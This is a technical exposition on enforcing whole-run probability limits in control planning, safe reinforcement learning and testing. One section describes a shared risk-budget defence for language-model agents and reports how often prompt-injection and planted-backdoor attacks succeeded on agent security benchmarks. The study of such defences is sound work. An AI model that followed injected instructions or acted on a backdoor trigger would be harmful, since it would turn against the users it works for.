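$$15 \times 100 \times 0.28 \times 24 \approx 10{,}000,$$

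when it would have to be below 0.4 to be of any use. The bound shrinks in proportion to the cell width, so the cells would have to be about 25,000 times narrower. The evidence that the robot meets its limit therefore comes from the 1,000 simulated runs.

A planner can avoid building the full table by planning only from the current state and revising the plan during the run, or by training a policy with reinforcement learning. Training the policy took between 91 and 132 minutes on the four delivery maps, and on three of the maps its successful runs had a higher cost than those planned with dynamic programming.

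## Keeping the limit when the plan is revised

Many real-time controllers use receding-horizon control. They plan some steps ahead, carry out the first step, then plan again from the new state. Each plan can meet a 1% limit even if the run as a whole is almost certain to include a violation.

### A fresh allowance with every plan

Suppose a controller plans 20 steps ahead, allows each plan a 1% risk, and replans at every step of a 1,000-step run. It carries out only the first step of each plan, so the risk over the whole run depends on how much of the 1% each plan assigns to its first step.

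| Where each plan puts its 1% | Risk of the step carried out | Whole-run risk |
|---|---|---|
| All in the last step | 0% | 0% |
| Evenly over the 20 steps | 0.05% | $1 - 0.9995^{1000} = 39\%$ |
| All in the first step | 1% | $1 - 0.99^{1000} = 99.996\%$ |

The chances of safety multiply here as they would for independent steps, because each plan calculates its risk from the current state.

A drone photographing a wall could behave as in the last row. Each plan keeps it close to the wall for one more step and then backs it away for the other 19, but the next plan delays the retreat again. Reallocating risk within each plan, as the online reallocation controller of 2026 does, does not limit the risk that builds up across plans.

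The wording of a guarantee can hide this problem. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, note that "joint chance constraint" can refer to all the boundaries at one step, to only the steps within one plan, or to the whole run, which they call "mission-wide". Anyone relying on a receding-horizon controller with a "joint" guarantee should check which of these its designers proved.

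### The risk left after a safe stretch

Let $r$ be the probability, calculated from the start, that a run has had a violation by now. Let $R$ be the average remaining risk among the runs that are still safe. The whole-run limit requires

$$r + (1-r)R \le \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R \le \frac{\Delta - r}{1 - r}.$$

With $\Delta = 1\%$ and 0.4% already spent, the safe runs may take an average further risk of

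$$\frac{0.01 - 0.004}{1 - 0.004} = 0.60\%.$$

In 10,000 runs, 100 may fail. About 40 have failed already, which leaves 60 failures for the other 9,960 runs.

A run with no violations so far has still used part of its 1% risk allowance. Suppose the steps already taken had a 0.4% chance of a violation. If every run that is still safe starts again with 1%, the whole-run risk rises to $0.4\% + 0.996 \times 1\% \approx 1.4\%$. The 0.4% still counts because the limit applies to all runs under the policy, including those that have already failed.

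### Different allowances for different outcomes

The formula limits only the average risk, so some runs can be riskier than others. Suppose half of the drones still flying after the first stretch are near a wall and half are in the middle of the corridor. Near the wall, even the safest plan has a 1.0% risk, so a controller that allowed at most 0.6% from every position would find no acceptable plan there. If the drones in the middle follow plans with a 0.2% risk, the average is 0.6% and the whole-run limit still holds.

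Now suppose the controller notices that a drone in the middle is using only 0.2% and relaxes its plan to 0.6%. If it does this in every such run, the average rises to 0.8% and the whole-run risk to 1.2%. No single run looks wrong, because the drones in the middle never exceed 0.6% and those near the wall have no safer plan. The controller allowed more risk in the lucky runs without checking whether the unlucky runs had already used it.

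Wang and Gros proved in 2021 that if a policy meets the whole-run limit at the start, the probability of staying safe for the rest of the run still meets it on average at every later step, with failed runs counted as zero. In an individual run, that probability can be much lower.

*Vulcan* (2018), a planning algorithm, lets designers set different risk limits for different histories. For example, a rover might take more risk once it has sent its data home. The algorithm assigns zero remaining risk to histories that contain a failure and divides the risk of safe histories by their probability of survival, so the average still equals the risk calculated at the start.

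### Execution risk

A planner can calculate the remaining risk by working backward from the end of the run. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, call this quantity the execution risk. They derived it for problems in which the planner has only partial or noisy observations. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) gives a derivation for states that the planner can observe. If $\rho(s)$ is the probability of a violation in the current state $s$, then

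$$\mathrm{er}(s) = \rho(s) + \big(1-\rho(s)\big)\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\,\mathrm{er}(s').$$

The sum is the average execution risk of the possible next states. At the last step, the execution risk is just $\rho(s)$. The factor $1-\rho(s)$ keeps a failed run from being counted again later, so the recursion gives the whole-run risk without the over-caution of the union bound. Requiring $\mathrm{er}(s) \le \Delta$ and solving for the sum gives the remaining-risk formula again.

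With partial observations, the planner works with a belief, a probability distribution over the states the system might be in. It has to update this belief assuming that no violation has occurred yet. Otherwise it would count the same possible violation at several steps.

The algorithm of Santana and colleagues searches a tree of actions and observations, and discards branches that are certain to be too risky. It identifies them using estimates of future risk that never exceed the true risk. In the drone example, if the risk for the drones in the middle is at least 0.2%, the risk for those near the wall can be at most about 1.0%, so the algorithm can immediately drop any plan near the wall with a higher risk.

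A branch that passes this test may still be too risky, because the drones in the middle might need more than 0.2%. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) points out that the algorithm can therefore keep an action that breaks the limit. A complete search would show whether an action does so, but a controller that has to act on time may stop the search early, so its risk estimates must never be too low. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives an example with a risk limit of two-thirds. The interrupted search counted an unexplored branch as free of risk, so it chose a plan whose risk it estimated at one-quarter.

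### Comparing each new plan with the old one

A controller can respect the average without tracking every other possible run. In their 2021 paper, Wang and Gros have it calculate how safe the old plan would be from the current state, and accept a new plan only if it is nearly as safe:

$$P(\text{safe to the end} \mid \text{new plan}) \;\ge\; \gamma_k \, P(\text{safe to the end} \mid \text{old plan}).$$

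With $\gamma_k = 1$, the new plan must be at least as safe as the old one. A drone near the wall can keep its 1.0% risk, but a drone in the middle must stay at or below 0.2%. In general, if the first plan is safe with probability $S_0$, the whole run is safe with probability at least $S_0$ times the product of the factors $\gamma_k$. The controller can always find an acceptable plan, because it can keep the old one.

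Wang and Gros tested the rule on a simulated linear system over 11 steps. The first plan had to be safe with a probability of 98%, and each of the ten revisions used $\gamma_k = 0.99$, which guarantees that a whole run is safe with a probability of at least $0.98 \times 0.99^{10} = 88.6\%$. Of 100,000 simulated runs, 99.88% were safe, so the controller used only about a hundredth of the allowed risk. They attribute this to the way they enforced the limit within each plan. For the first plan, their formula requires about 2,500 sampled noise sequences, and the plan has to be safe in all of them.

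The rule can also add caution by itself. If one plan is safer than necessary, the next has to be almost as safe. In the test, each revised plan had to be about 99% safe, although the whole run had to be only 88.6% safe.

The factors need to be chosen carefully for long runs, since 999 revisions with $\gamma_k = 0.99$ would leave almost no guarantee. A bigger restriction is that every plan must extend to the end of the run. Wang and Gros left shorter plans for future work, so their proof doesn't cover the controller with 20-step plans. That controller would need an upper limit on the risk after step 20, perhaps from a simple backup policy that lands the drone. In 2022 they wrote that they knew of no stochastic receding-horizon controller that rigorously guaranteed a mission-wide limit, and they described their own rule as tentative.

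### When no new plan meets the limit

When plans are short, the old plan ends before the new one, so keeping the old plan is no longer enough. If the noise is unbounded, a large enough gust can also leave the system in a state from which no plan meets the limit. In 2012 Ono proposed a weaker requirement, probabilistic resolvability. Under it, a controller that has an acceptable plan now must have at least a stated probability of finding one at later steps. Ono's controller guarantees both this and a joint chance constraint over a finite horizon.

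The probability that every replan finds a plan falls as the number of replans grows, just as the probability of staying safe does. If each replan succeeds 99.9% of the time, given that the previous one succeeded, the chance that 1,000 in a row succeed is only 37%. A failed replan isn't a violation, but the designer has to decide in advance what the controller does next and count the risk of that response toward the risk of the whole run.

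*Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025) proposes relaxing the constraints by the smallest amount that makes a plan possible, and proves that this relaxation has certain probabilistic properties. The paper leaves mission-wide limits for future work. Under such a limit, each relaxation would have to count toward the average remaining risk. Otherwise, repeated relaxations could push the total risk above $\Delta$ without the controller detecting it.

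### Mission-wide limits by dynamic programming

Wang and Gros (2022) explain why ordinary dynamic programming can't enforce a limit on the average probability of safety. Suppose a run must be safe with probability at least 90%, and the next step leads to one of two equally likely states, from which the run stays safe with probability 100% and 80%. The average is 90%, so the policy is acceptable, but a backward recursion that tests each state separately rejects the second state. A penalty that is linear in the probability of safety gives the same result whether it is applied before or after averaging, but a pass-or-fail test isn't linear.

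Their solution adds a function to the state. For every position, the function gives the probability density that the run is there and has been safe so far. The controller can therefore account for the probability, across all possible runs, that the policy has already become unsafe. The solution is very hard to compute, because the planner would need a table entry for every possible function. Their only example has two steps and one dimension.

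The recursion also seems to need a correction. As written, it chooses one action for the current state, but the next function also depends on the actions the policy would take in all the other states, so the planner would have to choose a whole policy at each step. The binary safety state described earlier avoids a function-valued state because it works with a linear penalty $\lambda$.

Cordiano and colleagues use a linear penalty for runs with no planned end. Before the run, they train neural networks to estimate the future cost for any state and any $\lambda$, so the controller only has to look one step ahead at each step. The controller chooses $\lambda$ once, from the starting state, and keeps it for the whole run. If it chose $\lambda$ again from every new state to meet the original limit, it would get the full risk allowance again each time.

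They simulated a vehicle steering around a rectangular obstacle, with a 10% limit on the risk of hitting it. They compared their controller with one that planned six steps ahead and replanned at every step. Each of the replanning controller's plans had to avoid the obstacle under 25 sampled noise sequences.

| | Learned controller | Replanning controller |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation, out of 200 | 4.5% | 17% |
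| Average cost | 528 | 672 |
| Average time per decision | 0.01 s | 2.94 s |

Cordiano and colleagues say that 25 samples were too few to meet the limit. Replanning may also have contributed, since each plan was checked only for its own six steps. The learned controller's cost is lower partly because in some runs the vehicle takes the shortest route and hits the obstacle.

The learned controller exceeded the 10% limit on runs with a violation from 17 of 185 other starting positions. From six of those 17, between 20% and 71% of runs had a violation. With 500 runs per position, sampling noise could explain some of the smaller excesses but not the largest. Cordiano and colleagues suggest errors in the neural networks or too little training data near the obstacle as possible causes.

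They also argue that their search for $\lambda$ ends with a single policy that meets the limit without a coin toss. The proof assumes that the risk converges during the search. This assumption can fail if the search keeps switching between a policy that is too risky and one that is safer than necessary, as in the earlier examples that needed a coin toss.

### A shared risk budget for language-model agents

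Language-model agents carry out tasks by calling tools, for example to read files or send email. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, proposed checking each action against a budget for the whole run. Each action has a score, which starts between 0.5 for low risk and 12 for critical risk, and rises if the action is irreversible, sends data outside the organisation or involves personal information. A second language model also rates the risk. The budget is 20.

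Before an action, the method samples 200 possible outputs, scores them and takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5%. It compares this tail score with the remaining budget, which is 20 minus the costs so far:

- If the tail score is lower, the action goes ahead.
- If the two are equal, the action goes ahead and the run then stops.
- If the tail score is higher, the method rejects the action, returns to the previous state and tries another. After about three failed attempts, it gives a fixed safe reply and ends the run.

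The budget doesn't depend on the length of the task. Under the rule-based part of the score, each read of a harmless file counts 0.4 against the budget, so 50 reads would use it up.

The limit applies to the tail of the cumulative cost, not the probability of any violation. An agent can take a harmful action and stay within the budget if the action's score is low enough. The stated aim is to keep the weighted average of the worst 5% of total costs at or below 20, but the step checks don't ensure even this. Suppose every action has a 1% chance of costing 95 and otherwise costs nothing. Each action's tail score is about 19, so the first action passes. If it costs nothing, the remaining budget is still 20, and the next action passes too. After 100 actions, 63% of runs have incurred the 95 cost, so the worst 5% average 95, nearly five times the budget.

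This is another form of the renewed allowance. The method subtracts harm that has occurred from the allowance, but not risk that the agent took and survived. To limit the tail of the total cost, it would have to subtract that risk too.

The method reduced successful attacks. Pan and colleagues tested it with four language models, none newer than GPT-5.2, on Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

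| Attack | No defence | Best other defence | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions inserted into the user's request | 76.9% | 63.9% | 45.2% |
| Instructions hidden in data the agent reads | 48.6% | 46.0% | 29.7% |
| A planted backdoor | 85.2% | 63.6% | 35.2% |

Success on ordinary tasks stayed about the same, at 63.6% with the method and 61.8% without it, but the computation took 2.34 times as long. On a second benchmark, AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-5.2 fell from 6.8% to 1.4%.

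Pan and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. For instructions inserted into the user's request, removing the budget raised the average attack success rate from 45% to 86%, and replacing the tail score with a plain average raised it to 79%. Neither test measures how much sharing the budget across steps helps, because that would require a version with the same check but a fresh budget at every step.

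Removing the extra weight on the worst outcomes raised the rate to 63%. This is hard to explain because, with the published settings, the largest weight is only about 5% higher than the smallest, so removing the weights should barely change the tail score.

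## Training a policy under a whole-run limit

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator, so the designer needs no formula for how the system responds to its actions. It can handle systems too large for a table of states, although on the delivery maps of Schmid, Miller and colleagues dynamic programming usually found lower-cost routes. The designer chooses a cost signal, which penalises unsafe behaviour at each step, and a limit on the expected total penalty. These replace the safety margins and step limits that the designer would otherwise set.

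### Charging every violation or only the first

The expected number of violating steps in a run is $p_1 + \dots + p_T$. By the union bound, keeping this sum at or below $\Delta$ enforces the whole-run limit. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) trained policies this way in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*. Their algorithm alternates between training the policy with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each violating step and adjusting $\lambda$ to bring the expected number of violations to $\Delta$. The penalty depends only on the current state, so any standard training algorithm can use it.

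Limiting the expected number of violating steps is convenient, but it brings the usual over-caution, by a factor equal to the average number of violating steps in a bad run. If a bad run contains one violation that lasts 20 steps on average, a limit of 0.01 on the expected number holds the policy to a whole-run risk of 0.05% instead of 1%.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, bound the return lost by replacing the whole-run limit with a limit of $\Delta$ expected violations. A bad run has at most $T$ violating steps, so any policy that meets the whole-run limit has at most $T\Delta$ expected violations. The best return under the whole-run limit therefore lies between the best returns under limits of $\Delta$ and $T\Delta$ expected violations. If relaxing the stricter limit raises the return at a rate of $\mu$ per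 expected violation, the loss is at most $\mu\Delta(T-1)$. For 100 steps and a 1% limit, that is about $\mu$, the value of one extra expected violation per run. The bound assumes that the policy class can represent any rule.

Counting only the first violation in each run removes the over-caution. The count is then 1 if the run contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected count is exactly the whole-run risk. The policy in the example could therefore take the full 1% risk. This expected count is the sum of first-violation probabilities that Cordiano and colleagues use.

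Under a whole-run limit, the state needs a flag for past violations, as in dynamic programming. Training algorithms usually learn a critic, a network that predicts future costs from the state. Without the flag, the critic averages over runs with and without an earlier violation, so its predictions are wrong for both.

Ending each run at its first violation makes the flag unnecessary, but it changes the return. In a navigation task that Chen and colleagues use, the reward at each step is minus the squared distance to the goal. If a collision ended the run, the robot would avoid all later penalties, so a robot far from the goal could gain by crashing.

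The training signal is also sparse. At a 1% risk and 1,000 steps per run, the policy receives about one penalty every 100,000 steps, and estimating the risk with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 runs. A near miss brings no penalty, and a brief violation brings the same penalty as a long one. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with methods that forbid a run from exceeding its cost budget. These methods treat all violations as equally bad, so they may give the policy little guidance on how to improve.

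### Benchmarks that limit the average cost

Much of the published evidence concerns a far looser requirement. Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, allows an expected cost of 25 in a run of 1,000 steps. In its navigation tasks, the cost is roughly the number of violating steps, so the union bound gives no guarantee about the whole-run risk. A 1% whole-run limit with the same cost signal would require replacing 25 with 0.01. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes such budgets from its own survival constraint.

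An average can hide very bad runs. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that costs nothing in 90 runs out of 100 and 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the budget. They tested finished policies from five standard methods, using 100 runs per policy. These are the results for PointGoal1, in which a robot drives to a goal past hazards:

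| Method | Return | Mean cost (limit 25) | Mean cost of the worst 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO met the cost limit on average, and its policies barely did the task. The worst tenth of their runs accounted for nearly three-quarters of the total cost. On two harder navigation tasks, the worst tenth of runs incurred 10 to 18 times the limit.

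Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of constraint, including one that adds the remaining budget to the state. On the navigation tasks, stricter settings drove the return toward zero while the worst runs stayed far over budget. On two tasks in which a simulated robot runs under a speed limit, several methods brought the worst runs within budget without losing the return. They suggest the results differed because safe runs with a high return were common in the running tasks and rare in navigation. They did not measure the share of runs with no violation, so these results can't be converted into whole-run risks.

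### Late risk under a discount

Most training algorithms multiply whatever happens at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. This keeps totals finite in endless runs and makes learning more stable. If the designer discounts the safety cost too, late violations almost disappear from the constraint. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation 500 steps after the start counts for

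$$0.99^{500} = 0.0066,$$

or 0.7% of one at the start. A policy that is perfectly safe for 500 steps and then certain to crash has a discounted first-violation cost of 0.66%, so it passes a 1% limit.

Paternain and colleagues explain discounting as a run of random length. Suppose that after each step the run continues with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise ends. It is still going at step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, so the expected number of violations before it ends is

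$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t p_t.$$

(Their derivation has an extra factor of $1-\gamma$, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ would understate this number a hundredfold.) A discounted limit on first violations is a correct whole-run limit for a task that ends at random after an average of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or 100 steps at this $\gamma$. It is the wrong limit for a task of 1,000 steps, even if the risk is spread evenly. If a policy has an independent 0.01% risk at every step, its discounted expected violations are about 1%, but its whole-run risk is 9.5%.

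The same paper proves a way to limit the risk over a chosen period. Every violation up to step $T_0$ has a weight of at least $\gamma^{T_0}$, so holding the discounted number of violations to $\gamma^{T_0}\Delta$ keeps the risk up to $T_0$ at or below $\Delta$. For 500 steps and a 1% limit, the discounted total must stay below 0.0066%. A policy with a constant step risk could then have a total risk of only about 0.03% over the 500 steps, a thirtieth of what the whole-run limit allows.

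A designer can instead discount the reward and leave the safety cost undiscounted, as Cordiano and colleagues do. The best policy then changes over time. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a unit of reward at step 500 is worth 152 times less than at the start, while a violation counts as much as it did at the start, so the policy becomes more cautious as the run goes on. Cordiano and colleagues add the current value of $\gamma^t$ to the state so that the policy can account for this. Many implementations don't make this correction. The methods that Tetteh and Fleming tested learned from discounted costs, although the benchmark uses undiscounted totals to evaluate policies.

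### Following the gradient of the safety probability

Training algorithms improve a policy by nudging its parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the objective, so they need the gradient of whatever they optimise. For years they had no usable formula for the gradient of the whole-run safety probability, which is one reason that designers used the union bound. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived one. Let $G$ be 1 if the whole run is safe and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ be the probability that the policy takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Then

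$$\nabla_\theta P(\text{run safe}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

After each safe run, the algorithm makes every action in that run slightly more likely, and after an unsafe run it changes nothing. Actions that tend to lead to violations become less likely only because other actions become more likely. The algorithm therefore learns almost nothing about safety from a policy that is almost never safe, and if a run has a single mistake at the end, it learns nothing from the earlier steps.

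Their 2023 paper reduces this waste by replacing $G$ at each step with the product of two numbers. The first is 1 if the run has been safe so far and 0 otherwise. The second is an estimate of the probability of staying safe from the next step to the end. A run that fails at step 80 now provides information about its first 80 steps. The method depends on the quality of the probability estimate. For the navigation task, the designers used a simple curve that rises with the distance to the nearest obstacle, and fitted its position and steepness to the recorded runs.

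The algorithm updates the multiplier $\lambda$ after each run. With a 5% limit, a safe run lowers $\lambda$ by 0.05 units and an unsafe run raises it by 0.95, so it has no net change when exactly 5% of runs are unsafe. Chen and colleagues prove that the average safety of all the policies produced during training eventually reaches the required level. The proof doesn't cover the last policy, which is the one a designer would normally use. It also assumes that the algorithm nearly optimises the policy before each change in $\lambda$, but in the experiments the algorithm took only one gradient step.

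In the clearest test, a simulated lunar lander had to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout a run of up to 1,000 steps with at least 95% probability. Chen and colleagues trained ten policies with each method and tested each policy on 200 new runs.

| Training method | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Limit on the expected total cost | 89.0% |
| Whole-run gradient, 2022 form | 93.3% |
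| Whole-run gradient, 2023 form | 95.3% |

Only the 2023 form reached the target on average, and its return was close to that of the unconstrained policies. The second row can't be an example of the union bound's over-caution, because any policy that met the union-bound version of the limit would have been safe in at least 95% of runs. Either the researchers set a looser limit on the total cost or the training failed to enforce it.

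The navigation task allows a fairer comparison. Chen and colleagues trained policies with many fixed penalties, some applied to each violating step and others to each unsafe run, and tested each policy on 500 runs. At the same level of safety, policies trained with the per-run penalty generally had a higher return than those trained with the per-step penalty.

They also report results for two Safety Gym tasks, the predecessors of those in Safety-Gymnasium. On PointGoal1, their method had a safety score of 94.3%, compared with 89.4% for a standard constrained method and 80.6% without a constraint. These scores are probably not shares of safe runs, because ten policies with five test runs each make 50 runs, and any share of 50 runs is a multiple of 2%. If they are shares of safe steps, every run could have included a violation even with a score of 94.3%.

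### Bellman distributional certificates

A policy gradient gives no guarantee about the policy that comes out of it. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, propose a method that does. It limits the probability that a run's discounted cost exceeds a budget $d$:

$$P\Big(\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t) > d\Big) \le \delta.$$

The method adds the remaining budget $b$ to the state. It rounds the starting budget down to a whole number of small units and rounds each step's cost up, so rounding can only make the test stricter. It also stops counting after $H$ steps, having first set aside a reserve $\alpha$ that covers the largest discounted cost possible after that point. If $q(s, b, h)$ is the probability that the budget runs out by step $H$, starting from state $s$ at step $h$, then

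$$q(s, b, h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\; q\big(s',\, b - \text{rounded cost},\, h+1\big),$$

where $a$ is the policy's action. This is a Bellman recursion, the backward calculation behind dynamic programming, applied to a probability.

The transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ are unknown, so the learner draws $n$ sample outcomes for every state and action. At each step of the recursion, it uses the worst transition probabilities that are reasonably consistent with those samples. The result is the certificate, an upper limit on the policy's risk. Among the policies whose certificate is low enough, the learner picks the one with the highest estimated return. If no policy qualifies, it returns "unresolved".

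The certificates hold for all candidate policies at once, with a stated confidence such as 95%. This matters because a search over many policies tends to pick one whose estimated risk is too low by chance. Testing each candidate separately would require a correction for the number of candidates, which can grow exponentially with the number of states. The certificates don't need this correction because the uncertainty is only about the transitions, which all policies share.

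A limit on any violation at all is a special case in which a violating step costs 1 and every other step costs 0. The budget is set to $d = \alpha$, because the method sets aside the reserve $\alpha$ and a budget of $d = 0$ would become negative, so every policy would fail. This leaves a rounded budget of exactly zero. Any violation in the first $H$ steps then exceeds the budget, because it costs at least one unit even after discounting. The certificate therefore limits the probability of any violation in those $H$ steps. The remaining budget has only two possible values, so it serves as the flag for past violations. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reserve of $\alpha = 0.0045$ makes $H$ about 1,000 steps, and a longer task needs a smaller reserve.

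With a larger budget, a policy can again meet the discounted limit despite high risk late in the run. One of Lu and Yi's experiments concerns a battery on a small power grid, where the cost at each step is the severity of line overloads, from 0 to 1. The budget is 0.30 and the discount factor is 0.85. If the grid had no overloads before step 20 and the maximum overload at every step from then on, the discounted total would be 0.26, still within the budget.

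Lu and Yi compared their method with a baseline that limits the expected cost to $\delta d$. This baseline also meets the constraint, because Markov's inequality caps the probability of exceeding $d$ at the expected cost divided by $d$. The union bound is the same argument applied to the number of violations. Besides the grid, Lu and Yi used a small artificial problem with eight decisions, each between a safe and a risky action.

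| | Artificial problem | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed probability of exceeding the budget | 13% | 15% |
| Candidate policies | 256 | 145 |
| Samples per state and action at which every trial gave a policy: certificates | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| The same: expected-cost baseline | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Return with the most data: certificates | 4.400 | 4.464 |
| The same: expected-cost baseline | 3.908 | 4.455 |
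| Best policy among the deterministic candidates | 4.404 | 4.464 |

Every policy the certificate method produced met its limit under the true probabilities. The baseline's policies in the artificial problem were also safe, but their return was 11% below the best. On the grid, the baseline's return was only 0.2% below the best, so replacing the expected-cost limit there did little except reduce the data needed.

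The required number of samples grows in proportion to

$$K\left(\frac{L^3}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{L}{\rho^2}\right),$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $K$ is the number of states times the number of actions, $L = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the average run length that the discount implies, $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss of return, and $\rho$ is the gap between the allowed risk and that of the policy used for comparison. Lu and Yi prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. Since $\rho$ has to be smaller than the allowed risk, strict limits are expensive. Going from a 10% limit to a 0.1% limit, with $\rho$ in the same proportion, multiplies the second term by 10,000.

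The guarantee also requires that the learner can sample any action in any state, which usually takes a simulator, and that each action can lead to only a few next states. The method needs a planner that can find the best certified policy. Lu and Yi show that this search is NP-hard in general, and in their experiments they checked every candidate.

A second version of the method trains a randomized policy without the table, using gradients of the violation probability, and then tests it on fresh runs. On the artificial problem, training took 168 million simulated runs. The selected policy had a true risk of 12.6% against the 13% limit and passed a test of 602,267 new runs. Its return was 4.295, below the 4.404 of the best deterministic policy, because training is guaranteed only to approach a point where small changes no longer help.

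### Violations before the policy is finished

Training a safe policy can involve many collisions. Chen and colleagues trained their navigation policy for 250,000 runs with a 5% limit on the chance of a collision in each run. Even if every policy during training had met that limit exactly, about 12,500 of the runs would have contained a collision. In a simulator these collisions use only computing time, but on a real robot they would rule the method out.

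Intermediate policies often exceed the limit as well. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) attributes many violations during training to critics that underestimate future costs. Optimizing for reward then steers the policy toward unsafe actions whose costs are underestimated. The paper's method stores the unsafe states that the policy has visited and adds an extra cost near them, which reduced violations in its experiments with little loss of performance.

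Claims about safety during training also depend on how researchers count violations. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) distinguishes three measures, each based on the amount by which a policy's expected cost exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 1% and training alternates between policies with risks of 0% and 2%. If negative excesses can cancel positive ones, the total is zero. If only positive excesses count, the total grows by one percentage point every two runs. The strictest measure requires every policy used in training to meet the limit, and half of the policies in this example exceed it.

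Even the strictest measure allows some violations. If every policy used during 100,000 training runs had a whole-run risk of exactly 1%, about 1,000 of those runs would contain a violation. A designer who trains on a physical system therefore needs a separate limit on the combined risk of all the training runs.

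## Testing whether a system meets the limit

A system can meet a whole-run limit in the model used to plan it but miss the limit in use. Schmid and colleagues found this when they planned policies on a grid and then tested them in a simulation of the continuous vehicle. Anyone who must approve a finished system therefore needs to run it and count the runs with a violation. This requires no union bound, but it can take a great many runs.

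### Clean runs and the rule of three

If the whole-run risk is $r$ and the runs are independent, $n$ runs are all clean (free of violations) with probability $(1-r)^n$. After $n$ clean runs, an evaluator can rule out, at 95% confidence, any risk that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time:

$$(1-r)^n < 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r > 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Drug-safety researchers call this bound the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they use it for the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. For 90% confidence the 3 becomes 2.3, and for 99% it becomes 4.6.

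The table gives the number of runs needed for 95% confidence that the risk is within the limit, with the larger figures rounded.

| Whole-run limit | No violations | One violation | Two violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,740 | 6,290 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,400 | 63,000 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

Confirming the one-in-a-million limit suggested earlier for a delivery robot would take three million trips without a violation, 300 times as many as its operator planned to make. Looser limits take far fewer runs to confirm. For a 5% limit at 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing trained policies, requires 45 runs with no violations, 77 with one or 105 with two.

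To pass a clean-record test reliably, a system has to be much safer than the limit. A system with a true risk of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a violation. The optimised plans of Ono and colleagues, which had a risk of about 0.95% under a 1% limit, would fail about 94% of the time. A designer may therefore have to make an optimised plan over-cautious again to pass the test.

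A larger test that tolerates some violations is fairer to systems well below the limit. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system whose true risk is about half the limit. With a 1% limit, a test of about 2,550 runs that allows up to 17 violations would pass such a system 90% of the time, and would pass a system with a risk of exactly 1% only 5% of the time.

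The evaluator has to fix the number of runs and the passing rule in advance. A system with a 1% risk has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three separate 299-run tests. If the evaluator restarts the count after every violation, almost any system will eventually produce 299 clean runs in a row. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) also considers developers who tune a system to pass, which is a reason to use test runs that the developers have not seen.

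### Testing single steps

Long runs are expensive, so an evaluator may want to test steps one at a time. Suppose there are $m$ step tests, divided equally among the $T$ steps, and each starts from an independently drawn state. They are all clean with probability

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-p_t)^{m/T} \;\le\; e^{-(m/T)(p_1+\dots+p_T)}.$$

If none of the $m$ step tests fails, the sum of the risks over all $T$ steps is therefore at most about $3T/m$ at 95% confidence, and by the union bound, so is the whole-run risk. For 100 steps and a 1% limit, the evaluator needs about 30,000 step tests, or 300 for each step. The 299 complete runs that would establish the same limit contain 29,900 steps, so testing the steps separately does not by itself reduce the number of steps to test.

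Testing steps separately is worse than testing complete runs if violations persist. Suppose 0.1% of runs contain a violation and each violation lasts ten steps on average. A test of 299 complete runs would find no violations 74% of the time. But the step risks add up to 1%, so 30,000 step tests would find none only 5% of the time. The evaluator can avoid most of this disadvantage by starting every test in a safe state and counting only transitions into violation, as Frey and colleagues do in their bound.

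Certifying every step separately takes far more tests. To show that each of the 100 steps has a risk of at most 0.01%, the evaluator would need about 30,000 tests per step without a failure, or three million in total. Tiny step limits cause the same problem in calibration.

### States that the system reaches

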